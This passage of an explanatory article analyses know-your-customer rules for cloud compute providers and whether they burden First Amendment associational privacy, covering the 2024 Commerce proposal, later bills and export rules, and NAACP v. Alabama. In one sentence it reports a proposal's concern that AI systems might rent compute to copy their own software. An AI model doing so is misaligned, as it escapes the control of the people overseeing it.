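# Know-your-customer rules for cloud compute and associational privacy

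## Identifying cloud customers and the privacy of association

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud compute legally require companies that rent out computing power to establish who their customers are, and often to monitor them and report some of them to the government. The idea entered US policy with an executive order in January 2021. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law-journal article on the constitutional problems of such rules, describes the order's aim as deterring foreign hackers from using American cloud services. Later proposals also aim to show the government who is training powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models.

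Customer records can also show who works with whom. The First Amendment to the US Constitution gives people some protection against having to tell the government which groups they belong to or support. Whether that protection helps cloud customers is unsettled.

### Compute and the companies that rent it out

Compute is the processing power needed to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations called floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second, and the compute that goes into a model is the combined speed of all the chips multiplied by the time they run. A training run is the single large computation that produces a model from data. Using the finished model to answer users' requests, called inference, also takes compute.

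Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest publicly known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, and that the compute used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Lawmakers who want to reach only the most powerful models therefore often set a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a duty applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, and 10^26 is common in US rules. A fixed threshold soon covers many more models, so, as Epoch AI points out, regulators will have to raise it over time or cope with the larger number.

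If an AI chip performs 10^15 operations a second, a realistic order of magnitude, it can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. A customer would then need about 28 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, which would take 58 days with 20,000 chips working at full speed.

Few developers build data centers on that scale for themselves. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes the preference for renting to the large upfront cost of buildings and hardware and to economies of scale. A company that rents out computing power from its data centers is called an operator, or cloud provider. Most US rules use the legal category infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) describes as remote access to servers, storage, networking and virtualization. The customer decides what to run on the machines.

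Even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In the cloud market as a whole, which includes much ordinary business computing, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a combined share of 61% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). A government that could see the large accounts of half a dozen operators would see most of the large-scale training on rented machines.

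Know-your-customer rules for cloud compute would not reveal all training. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably work mostly on chips that their parent companies own, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, so they are not customers in the usual sense, and Meta has no cloud division. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover such in-house use, since a company could otherwise avoid a rule by classifying its own training as internal.

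Much of the legal argument depends on the limits of what an operator can learn about a tenant. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, observe that operators bill for chips by the hour and can therefore work out a customer's total operations from the bill. Heim and colleagues add that basic data on how the hardware behaves would probably let an operator distinguish training from inference. The distinction matters because a large bill alone doesn't show whether a customer is training models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and training, and serving users. An operator cannot tell what data a customer is training on, or which safety tests it has run, without access to the customer's code and data. The big three operators have made that access difficult even for themselves.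 Lu describes how all three offer encryption and "confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps data unreadable to the operator while the chips process it.

### Know-your-customer duties and their origin in banking

KYC began in banking as a way to find money launderers. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 statute that Congress has since expanded, a US bank must have a customer identification program, a written procedure for collecting and verifying customers' identities. According to Egan and Heim, the bank must also assess the risk that each customer poses, examine the riskier ones more closely, and identify the "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control a corporate customer. It must monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury Department bureau that enforces the rules.

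The know-your-customer model entered AI policy because of a gap in export controls. From October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese firm that could not buy the chips could still rent time on them, and, as Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, US cloud companies were not obliged to verify who was renting. They preferred identification to a ban because an operator can monitor how much a customer uses rented chips and cut off access at any time, while a seller cannot recall exported chips. They also wanted the scheme to cover American developers, so that officials would know which companies were working at the frontier. They expected the burden to be small, because a threshold at the size of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would have caught only a handful of models. They conceded that some dangerous models need little compute and would fall below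 the threshold, and that operators would find it hard to check what customers said about their plans.

The Commerce Department proposed a KYC rule for foreign customers in January 2024 and adopted an export-control rule on remote access in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the export-control rule requires a license for advanced chips bound for data centers that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

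### Associational privacy and the tests that courts apply

Associational privacy is the First Amendment interest in keeping one's membership in a group, or support for it, from the government. If a city could demand a tenants' union's membership list, for example, some tenants would not join. The legal demand is called compelled disclosure, and when people give up a lawful activity because they fear the consequences of exposure, lawyers call it a chilling effect. Constitutional protection is strongest for expressive association, which means joining with others to speak, advocate, worship or pursue similar protected ends. In the leading case, *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court barred Alabama from forcing the civil rights organization to disclose its membership lists.

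Privacy of association differs from two related rights. Anonymity is the interest in speaking or acting without giving one's name, and a person can claim it without belonging to any group. Freedom from compelled speech protects people from being forced to say things, and in a dispute over compute it would mainly belong to the operator, who has to write the report. Lu examines the operator's claim and expects it to fail for routine facts such as names, payment details and the amount of compute, because courts review compelled statements of plain commercial fact leniently. Lu's First Amendment analysis does not address the customers' freedom of association.

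How hard the government must work to defend a law depends on the right at stake. Courts sort the cases into levels of scrutiny.

| Level of scrutiny | What the law needs in order to stand | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | A rational connection to a legitimate government interest | Ordinary economic regulation |
| Intermediate | An important interest, and a burden not substantially greater than that interest requires | Speech rules that ignore content, such as noise limits |
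| Exacting | A substantial relation to a sufficiently important interest, and narrow tailoring to it | Compelled disclosure of members or donors |
| Strict | A compelling interest, and the least restrictive means of serving it | Speech rules that single out content |

Under exacting scrutiny, a rule must be narrowly tailored, meaning that its burden must reasonably fit its aim. The government does not have to choose the least restrictive means, as it would under strict scrutiny, but it must justify how much information it collects. Under rational-basis review, it would hardly have to justify that at all. The choice of test could therefore decide a challenge to a know-your-customer rule for cloud compute.

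The form of the lawsuit also affects what a challenger must prove and whom a win protects. A facial challenge attacks a rule as a whole. Outside First Amendment cases, the challenger must usually show that the rule has no valid application. In First Amendment cases, it can be enough to show that the rule has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications relative to its legitimate ones. An as-applied challenge contests the rule's use against a particular person or group, and a win generally protects only the challenger.

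Example: Reporting a religious society's account

A rule might require cloud operators to report every customer with a large account, including a religious society whose members pooled their money to train a translation model. In an as-applied challenge, the society would offer evidence that the report exposes its donors to harm. In a facial challenge, it would have to address the rule's effect on all reported customers, most of which are businesses with no donors to protect.

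None of these tests applies to a cloud company acting on its own. The Constitution restrains governments, so a company that decides for commercial reasons to ask for a passport does not violate anyone's First Amendment rights. If a statute or regulation requires the company to ask, the customer can challenge that requirement, even though a private employee collects the information.

Some cases fall between those positions because a company searches its customers' files partly for its own reasons and partly to help the police. Lu draws on decisions about child sexual abuse material, which federal law requires online services to report when they learn of it but not to look for. Several federal appeals courts have therefore treated voluntary scanning as private conduct. Lu argues that, by the same reasoning, the 2024 Commerce proposal would not have turned operators into government agents, because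 it covered training runs they already knew about. A duty to inspect customers' data might well make them government agents.

Those decisions arose under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. It offers cloud customers limited help because, under the third-party doctrine, information that a person voluntarily gives to a business is generally unprotected. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) to the telephone numbers that a caller dials. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it declined to extend the doctrine to cell-phone location records, which reveal a great deal and which people hardly choose to share. Lu infers that billing records and compute totals are probably unprotected, while encrypted files probably keep their protection. On that view, a KYC rule limited to identity and usage would survive a Fourth Amendment challenge. The third-party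 doctrine is a rule about searches, however. A customer who objects that a report will expose its supporters is making a First Amendment claim, which courts analyze separately.

### The question in its parts

Whether a compute KYC rule violates the right of association depends on four things, and a challenger could lose on any of them.

How much the rule exposes a customer's associations depends on what it makes operators collect and hand over. A company's name and billing address reveal little about who supports it. The list that Egan and Heim suggested in 2023 is much broader and includes directors, board members, the home addresses of beneficial owners and a general account of what the compute is for.

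A cloud operator and its customer are seller and buyer, and a purchase is not obviously an association of the kind that the First Amendment protects. The people behind the customer have a better argument, if the records identify them as members, donors or collaborators in a common cause. That argument is harder to make against rules that cover only the largest purchases of compute. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, and few churches or campaign groups spend that much on computing. A duty to identify every account holder would reach many small groups. If the rules cover only foreigners, a court may first have to decide whether the customer has First Amendment rights at all, since a foreign organization abroad may have none.

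That answer largely determines which test applies. A court would probably require only a rational basis if the records show nothing but commerce, but the case for exacting scrutiny is much stronger if they expose membership or support.

National security will almost certainly count as a sufficiently important interest, so the dispute over whether the rule passes is likely to be about fit, meaning how many people the government has to identify to find the few whose training runs concern it.

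No court appears to have decided these questions for a compute KYC duty. Lu's fall 2025 article cites no such ruling, though one may have come since, and it argues from cases about telephones, email and scanned files. For now, the questions have to be answered from the text of the rules and from precedents about other kinds of records.

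## What operators would have to collect, keep and report

The most comprehensive American design is a regulation that the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed in January 2024. It covers a cloud account from sign-up to a possible report to the government, and sets penalties for operators that do not comply. Later bills and rules differ mainly in which customers they cover and how much information operators would disclose.

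### Signing up

Under the proposal, every American company that rents out processing, storage, networking or other basic computing resources would need a written customer identification program. The requirement would have no minimum size, and it would cover free trials and the kind of small virtual server that might host a personal website. Most of the accounts covered would have nothing to do with AI.

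The proposal targets foreign customers, but an operator cannot identify them without asking everyone. The operator must therefore determine whether each potential customer is a "U.S. person". That term covers citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under American law and anyone located in the United States, including a French student in Boston. The operator must also determine this for every beneficial owner, meaning an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners are U.S. persons, the remaining duties do not apply to the account.

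Americans would still have to show that they are American. The operator would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to determine the true identity of anyone who claims to be a U.S. person, and having customers tick a box is unlikely to be enough. The proposal lets the operator decide what to ask Americans for, and a cautious company might well demand the same documents from everybody because one procedure is simpler than two.

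From each foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner, the operator must obtain at least the following:

- full legal name or, for an organization, every name under which it does business
- a home or business address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- for an organization, the jurisdiction that governs it and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, account number or cryptocurrency wallet address
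- an email address and telephone number
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which anyone uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

Most of these items identify whoever runs the organization or pays its bills. The proposal does not require a list of members or donors. IP records could reveal more, because they accumulate for as long as people use the account. The Department of Commerce ties them to continuing checks on who owns or controls the account, but if volunteers connect from home, the log will also contain their home IP addresses and when they worked.

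Example: A charity with a director abroad

An environmental charity incorporated in Delaware rents a server to store satellite images. The charity is a U.S. person, but its executive director, a Canadian citizen living in Toronto, is not. The director also exercises substantial control over the charity, so the operator must collect the director's name, address and contact details. The operator doesn't have to record the charity's members, because none of them controls the charity. Its records could well include a foreign supporter who paid the cloud bill with a personal credit card, as the source of payment.

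### Verification and records

The operator must verify a foreign customer's identity before opening the account. It may use documents, other methods such as database checks, or both, as long as it reaches a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. If the usual methods fail to verify an organization's identity, the operator must gather more information about the individuals behind it, including those who sign for the account.

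The program must also state when the operator will refuse or close an account because verification has failed, and what restricted or closely monitored use it will allow while checks continue. It must provide some form of redress too. A foreign customer has no lawful way to stay anonymous, however small the account.

The operator must keep the identifying information, a copy or description of any document it relied on, the results of its other checks and a note of how it resolved any discrepancy. It must keep these records for at least two years after the customer closes the account or last uses it. Customers must tell the operator when they add beneficial owners, and the operator must recheck its information periodically.

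It is less clear whether operators must keep the documents they collect from Americans. The record-keeping paragraph begins with all information obtained through the identification procedures, which include screening Americans. But the minimum contents concern only foreign customers and owners, and verified American accounts are exempt from the rest of the rules. An operator would have a practical reason to keep the Americans' documents anyway, since it might later have to prove that its due diligence was reasonable.

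Most of these files would stay with the operator. The Department of Commerce would receive an annual certification describing the identification program, with the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers and details of foreign accounts whose holders the operator could not verify. It could also require the operator to supply a copy of the program within ten days. The department says the customer records are meant to help law enforcement agencies that request them. The proposal would therefore create a file on the typical foreign customer that the government could seek later, without adding the customer's name to a government list.

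Operators would also have to use encryption or other means to prevent other companies, and employees with no need to know, from seeing the files. These limits would not have to apply when operators share threat information or advice on security practices with each other. Under the definition of a customer identification program, the program should also cover how the operator notifies customers about the disclosure of their information, but the detailed requirements give no further detail about this notice.

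### Monitoring

The annual certification comes close to requiring operators to inspect what customers do on rented machines, though the proposal contains no general duty to do so. Operators must describe the tools they use to detect malicious cyber activity and training runs that could produce a model of concern. An operator with no such tools would have to leave those answers blank on a form that the department uses to decide whom to investigate.

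Operators could avoid the identification duties by monitoring accounts more closely. The Department of Commerce may exempt a company that runs an approved program for deterring abuse, which means compiling a list of "red flags", watching accounts for them and responding. Responses may range from contacting the customer to closing the account or notifying the police. When deciding on an exemption, the department would consider whether the company voluntarily cooperates with law enforcement and has joined an industry consortium for sharing data in privacy-preserving ways.

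The exemption would have mixed effects on privacy, since customers of an exempt operator might not have to produce identity documents but would be monitored more closely. Exempt operators would still have to report large training runs.

### When an operator must report a training run

An operator must report a transaction when three conditions are met. The transaction must be by, for or on behalf of a foreign person. It must result, or be capable of resulting, in the training of a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities or running social engineering attacks. The operator must also have "knowledge" of the transaction.

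"Knowledge" is a term from the export regulations, where it includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer it from a company's willful avoidance of the facts. Lu is therefore right in law that the proposal covered only training runs operators already knew about, but this slightly understates what they would have to do in practice. An operator need not search its customers' data, but ignoring an order for thousands of chips would be risky.

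The Department of Commerce left the technical conditions for reporting, including how large a model had to be, to interpretive rules that it would publish later. The definitions offer a partial guide. They refer to general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training, but they also allow for other models with "technical parameters of concern". A customer reading the proposal in 2024 could not have worked out whether its project would be reportable.

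The department's examples show that the duty extends beyond ordinary rental. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits. The investment is reportable because the company has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a covered model. In another, an American company starts training a model for a foreign client, and the model does not initially meet the technical conditions. The transaction becomes reportable when adjustments during training give the company reason to believe that the model will meet them.

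The operator has 15 days to report. It must send the department the customer's name, addresses, payment details, contact details and IP records, which is nearly everything that it collected at sign-up. To these it adds facts about the training run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, apparently including the type of AI chip
- the measures that protect the model's weights, which are the numerical values that determine its output
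- security incidents in the previous four years that exposed weights or source code, or did other serious damage.

The operator would not normally know several of these things. Its records show how many chips a customer rented, but are unlikely to show whether someone stole the customer's source code three years earlier. To complete the form, it would have to ask the customer.

After an operator files a report, the department can ask for further information on activities or risks that raise national security concerns, and the operator must answer within 15 days. The proposal sets no outer limit on what the department can ask about, so its requests could include questions about the contents of a model.

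### Resellers and penalties

Many customers rent from a company that has rented capacity from a larger operator. To stop foreign customers from avoiding the checks this way, the proposal would make American operators responsible for their foreign resellers. Each reseller would need its own identification program that meets the same standards. It would report a large training run to the American operator within 15 days, and the operator would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. An operator that knows a reseller has failed to correct its shortcomings would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

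An American operator would depend on a foreign reseller to collect passports and addresses from people the operator never deals with. Privacy laws in the reseller's home country might also restrict what it can send to the United States.

The Secretary of Commerce could also prohibit or restrict accounts held by particular foreign persons, or by people in foreign jurisdictions where abuse is common. Such a "special measure" would lapse after 365 days unless the department extended it, and operators would have at least 180 days to comply.

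The penalties come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It could reach $200 million on a training contract worth $100 million. A willful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The proposal has no comparable penalty for collecting too much, so an operator in doubt has an incentive to collect and report more.

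### Where the proposal came from, and its status

The Department of Commerce bases the proposal on two executive orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984, signed on January 19, 2021, directed the department to propose rules for verifying foreign cloud customers and keeping records about them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, added the reports on foreign customers' training runs.

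The 2023 order also gave a provisional threshold to use until the department set its own technical conditions. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and used a computing cluster in a single data center with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. That is roughly the speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a widely used AI processor.

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which called for the training-run report. He did not revoke Executive Order 13984, which called for the identification duties. The Commerce Department could probably not adopt the reporting requirement without a new order, because the requirement depends on emergency powers that the president has to delegate.

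The text was still a proposal two months after the revocation, and the department does not appear to have finalized it since. No operator has to comply with it. It is still the most useful example for a constitutional analysis because it specifies data fields, deadlines and recipients that other plans leave open.

### What the thresholds mean in money

A compute threshold determines what kind of customer a rule can reach. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, but in real training it achieves perhaps 4 × 10^14, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate a chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. If an hour costs $2, the price of a training run follows directly:

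cost = (operations ÷ 1.44 × 10^18) × $2

The developer can estimate the number of operations before renting anything:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, or word fragment, in the training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

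| Threshold | H100 hours | Cost at $2 an hour | A model that would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $139,000 | 7 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $13.9 million | 100 billion parameters, 17 trillion tokens |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $139 million | 1 trillion parameters, 17 trillion tokens |

Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That threshold applied to developers' own reports, not to the reports on foreign cloud customers. The difference between the two thresholds matters a good deal to the right of association. Hardly anyone except a large company or a government spends $139 million on a single computation, but a university laboratory, a patients' group or a well-funded church could spend $139,000.

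These costs cover only the final run, not failed attempts, staff or data. They also fall over time. If the price of computing halves, a run of 10^26 operations will cost about $70 million, and a rule with a fixed threshold will start to apply to less wealthy customers.

The operator has to estimate the number of operations from the chip-hours it bills, because it seldom knows the number of parameters or tokens. It must also guess how efficiently the customer used the chips. If it billed 69 million chip-hours, an efficiency of 30% implies about 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, while 50% implies about 1.25 × 10^26, which is above it. An operator worried about penalties would presumably report such a customer.

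### The policy case and the other designs

The case for these duties goes beyond catching foreign hackers. Egan and Heim argue that rental records would give the government warning of sudden advances in AI and help it check whether leading companies keep their voluntary safety commitments. Governments could also enforce later safety rules through operators, since a developer that needs a large cluster has to approach one of a few companies. Egan and Heim also foresee AI systems trying to rent computing power for themselves, for instance to copy their own software. An operator required to verify that each customer is a real person or a lawful organization would have a chance to stop them.

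They see little loss of privacy in controlling how much computing power Chinese customers use, because operators already have the usage data. That is a fair point about chip-hours, but it does not cover home addresses, lists of beneficial owners or reports to the government, which operators do not need for billing.

Egan and Heim would have operators collect information on customers above a compute threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report customers that match "high-risk" profiles set by the government. Officials would revise the threshold periodically as training became more efficient. Unlike the Commerce proposal, the scheme would exempt small accounts, but it would apply to Americans.

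A California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed a duty that covered domestic customers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill was mainly about the safety duties of AI developers, but one section applied to companies that operate large computing clusters. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details and contact details, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. The threshold was initially 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

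The bill would have required the operator to log IP addresses, keep records for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. These requirements applied regardless of the customer's nationality. Newsom objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, so his veto is weak evidence of the political prospects of customer checks.

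Senate bill S. 5616 of December 2024 would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models, and imposed know-your-customer and reporting duties on large data centers and cloud companies. It expired within weeks, when that Congress ended. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the department use export controls to regulate remote use of controlled chips, much as it regulates shipments. The act does not list what customer information companies must collect, so the burden on customers would depend on the department's later rules.

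The executive branch has already attached customer checks to chip exports. In January 2026, the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, changed how officials assess applications to export certain chips to China. One condition is that the final recipient will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A company in China that receives the chips would therefore screen its own users to satisfy an American licensing official.

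At one end of the range, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026 relies on voluntary reporting, so it is hard to describe as compelled disclosure unless officials pressure operators to take part. At the other end, Microsoft, which had proposed know-your-customer checks in 2023, renewed its call for mandatory screening in December 2026. As one of the largest operators, it would have to do much of the screening itself, but a mandate would also bind competitors that might otherwise win customers by asking fewer questions.

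| Design | Customers concerned | What the operator does | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Those above a compute threshold, American or foreign | Keeps records and reports high-risk customers | Academic proposal |
| Department of Commerce, January 2024 | Everyone at sign-up, then foreign customers and owners | Verifies identity, keeps records and reports large training runs | Proposed |
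| SB 1047, 2024 | Anyone renting enough to train a covered model | Records identity and purpose, and gives records to the attorney general on request | Vetoed |
| S. 5616, December 2024 | Customers of large data centers and cloud companies | Checks customers and reports to a new federal office | Expired |
| License conditions, January 2026 | Remote users of certain chips exported to China | Screens out unauthorized users | Adopted |
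| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of controlled chips | Follows whatever rules the department writes | Passed by the House in January 2026 |
| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Cloud customers | Reports voluntarily | Voluntary scheme |
| Microsoft, December 2026 | Cloud customers | Screens them under a legal mandate | Company proposal |

### The export rule of November 2026

The newest measure in force is an export control, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, regulation identifier number 0694-AK50). It is an interim final rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026 but remains open for public comment until January 19, 2027. It uses "Super Intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence", following an executive order on terminology.

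The rule closes a gap that the bureau itself created. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that the export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips that they could not buy. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said it aimed to align the treatment of remote access with existing controls on physical shipments.

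Its central provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, regulates the chips, not the rental contract. The license requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It applies when a company has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data center that will serve restricted customers on a significant scale. Those customers include companies based in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries such as China, and companies based elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Officials decide each license application individually.

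If a foreign data center bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant amount of compute to a Chinese company, the owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, then needs a license. Data centers that were already serving such companies when the rule took effect have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one, or they face restrictions on future exports to them.

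Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. A chip seller has to ask a data center who its customers are, and the data center has to identify each relevant tenant's ultimate parent company.

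This is much narrower than the identification program Commerce proposed in 2024. An operator mainly needs to know where a company has its headquarters and who owns it. Operators do not file a list of tenants, and the government learns of a particular tenant mainly when someone applies for a license. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online retailers use to suggest products. To rely on this exemption, an operator will have to find out what the customer is using the chips for, which is more intrusive than asking where its head office is.

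Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed in the export regulations. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is about 15,800, and roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. Renting that many at $2 an hour each costs about $13 million a year.

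TPP measures speed, whereas the thresholds in the earlier designs measure the total work in a training run. A customer running 760 H100s at the realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second would perform just under 10^25 operations in a year and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The November rule therefore applies to customers far smaller than the developers of the most powerful models. It also covers a company that uses the chips only to answer users' requests, because the threshold doesn't depend on training.

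How small a tenant the operator must examine depends on whether the rule totals compute for each customer or across all customers linked to the listed countries. The bureau's introduction to the rule refers to compute provided to "an entity" in those countries, which suggests a separate count for each customer. Morrison Foerster writes of access by "companies" and notes that operators must combine data centers that work as a unit. It advises operators with several sites to consider separating customers linked to the listed countries from others. If the total includes all such customers, an operator cannot safely ignore a tenant with ten chips, because it might have a hundred such tenants.

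The license requirement applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so it mainly affects data centers outside the United States. An American group that rents from an American data center would not normally encounter it. The requirement may still have wider effects. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026) reported in December that Bitdeer, a Singapore-based cloud company, had blocked connections to its AI services from the arms-embargoed countries and strengthened its know-your-customer reviews for all customers, wherever they were.

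This is one company, and the short report does not describe what the new reviews involve or mention the November rule by name. But the reviews make sense because a Chinese-owned firm can connect from Frankfurt or Chicago through a subsidiary with a local name, so blocking Chinese connections will not stop it. The operator has to ask customers about ownership, including some who turn out to have no connection with China.

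## Why forced disclosure of members can violate the First Amendment

The leading case on associational privacy began with an ordinary business regulation. Alabama, like many states, required out-of-state corporations to register before doing business there. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a nonprofit corporation from New York, had operated affiliates in Alabama since 1918 and a regional office since 1951. It had never registered because it believed the law did not apply to it.

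In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the NAACP from the state. He complained that it had recruited members, helped Black students seeking admission to the state university and supported the Montgomery bus boycott. The same day, without hearing from the NAACP, a state court ordered it to stop its activities in Alabama and forbade it even to register.

### Alabama's demand for the membership lists

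The attorney general then asked for bank statements, leases, deeds and the names and addresses of all the NAACP's members in Alabama. The court ordered the NAACP to produce most of these records, including the names. When the NAACP did not comply, the court held it in contempt and imposed a $10,000 fine that would rise to $100,000 after five days if it still had not complied. The NAACP handed over nearly everything except the membership lists, and the court raised the fine. Under Alabama law, an organization in contempt could not get a hearing on the original suit, so the NAACP could not contest its expulsion without first disclosing the names.

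In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the contempt judgment and the fine. It reasoned in five steps, and each raises a question about cloud customers.

1. The NAACP could assert its members' rights. A party to a lawsuit can usually rely only on its own constitutional rights. But members who came to court themselves would have had to reveal the membership they wanted to keep private. The Court also considered the NAACP and its members "in every practical sense identical", and thought that the organization itself would probably lose members and money.
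2. The members were exercising a protected freedom. People often advocate more effectively in groups, and the Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits what states may do, protects their freedom to associate for that purpose.
3. Disclosure would probably deter them. The NAACP showed, and Alabama did not dispute, that ordinary members whose names had come out in the past had faced economic reprisals, lost jobs, threats of violence and public hostility. Some members might therefore leave, and other people might not join.
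4. Private retaliation counted against the state. Alabama argued that any pressure on members would come from the community. The Court answered that private people could act on the names only after the state had used its power to obtain them.
5. Alabama had not justified its demand for these particular names. The attorney general wanted them only to establish whether the NAACP was doing business in Alabama without registering. The NAACP had already admitted its activities and offered to register, so the names of ordinary members had no substantial bearing on the case.

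The first step is harder to apply to a compute rule because the operator holds the records, whereas the NAACP was defending its own list. An operator and its customers are separate businesses with different interests, so the operator could not easily claim to be identical to them. The customer would probably have to sue, and only a customer with members or donors could sue on their behalf.

The fifth step also leaves the government considerable latitude to require disclosure. The NAACP had given Alabama the names of its directors and officers, the number of its members in the state and the amount of their dues, and the Court saw no apparent constitutional objection to this on the facts of the case. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal asks mainly for similar information about the people who own or run an organization, and a customer has a weaker claim to withhold its director's name than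 its members' names.

Alabama's supreme court resisted the ruling and affirmed the contempt fine again, according to *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Alabama*, a page in the case library of FIRE, a free-speech organization. The state judges said the U.S. Supreme Court had been mistaken about how far the NAACP had complied. The NAACP did not return to Alabama until 1964, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *NAACP v. Alabama*. It had kept its members' names private, but it could not operate in the state for eight years.

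### The Ku Klux Klan exception

Thirty years before the Alabama case, the Supreme Court had let a state demand a full membership list. *Bryant v. Zimmerman* (1928) concerned a New York law covering associations that had at least 20 members and required an oath. These associations had to file their constitution, rules and oath with the secretary of state, along with lists of their officers and members. Anyone who stayed in such a group knowing that it had not complied committed a crime. New York charged Bryant, a member of the Ku Klux Klan in Buffalo.

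In 1928, the Court upheld the law as a reasonable use of the state's power to protect the public. It accepted that New York was entitled to know who belonged to such a group. It also accepted that putting the names in public files would discourage members from violating other people's rights, and counted this in the law's favor.

Bryant also objected that the law exempted labor unions and fraternal orders such as the Masons and the Knights of Columbus, some of which had oaths too. The Court found a real difference between these groups and the Klan. It assumed that the legislature knew of the Klan's campaign against Catholics, Jews and Black people, and knew that some members punished supposed crimes themselves. In 1958 the Court relied on this record of intimidation and violence to distinguish the Klan from the NAACP. It added that the Klan had refused to give New York any information.

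*Bryant* is an uncertain guide to modern disclosure laws. The Court treated membership as one personal liberty among many and asked only whether the regulation was reasonable. It did not consider whether members had a separate interest in privacy. *The Supreme Court, Education, and the KKK in the 1920s*, a law article, links the decision to the justices' hostility to the Klan, which had promoted laws against private schools. The case gives some support to a rule aimed at a class of customers with a documented record of harm, but much less to a rule that requires identifying every customer.

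States could also use such laws against groups other than their original targets. Louisiana passed a membership-list law in 1924, reportedly to curb the Klan, and later sued to enforce it against the NAACP. Some local NAACP affiliates filed their lists, and members then reportedly suffered economic reprisals.

### Connection and breadth

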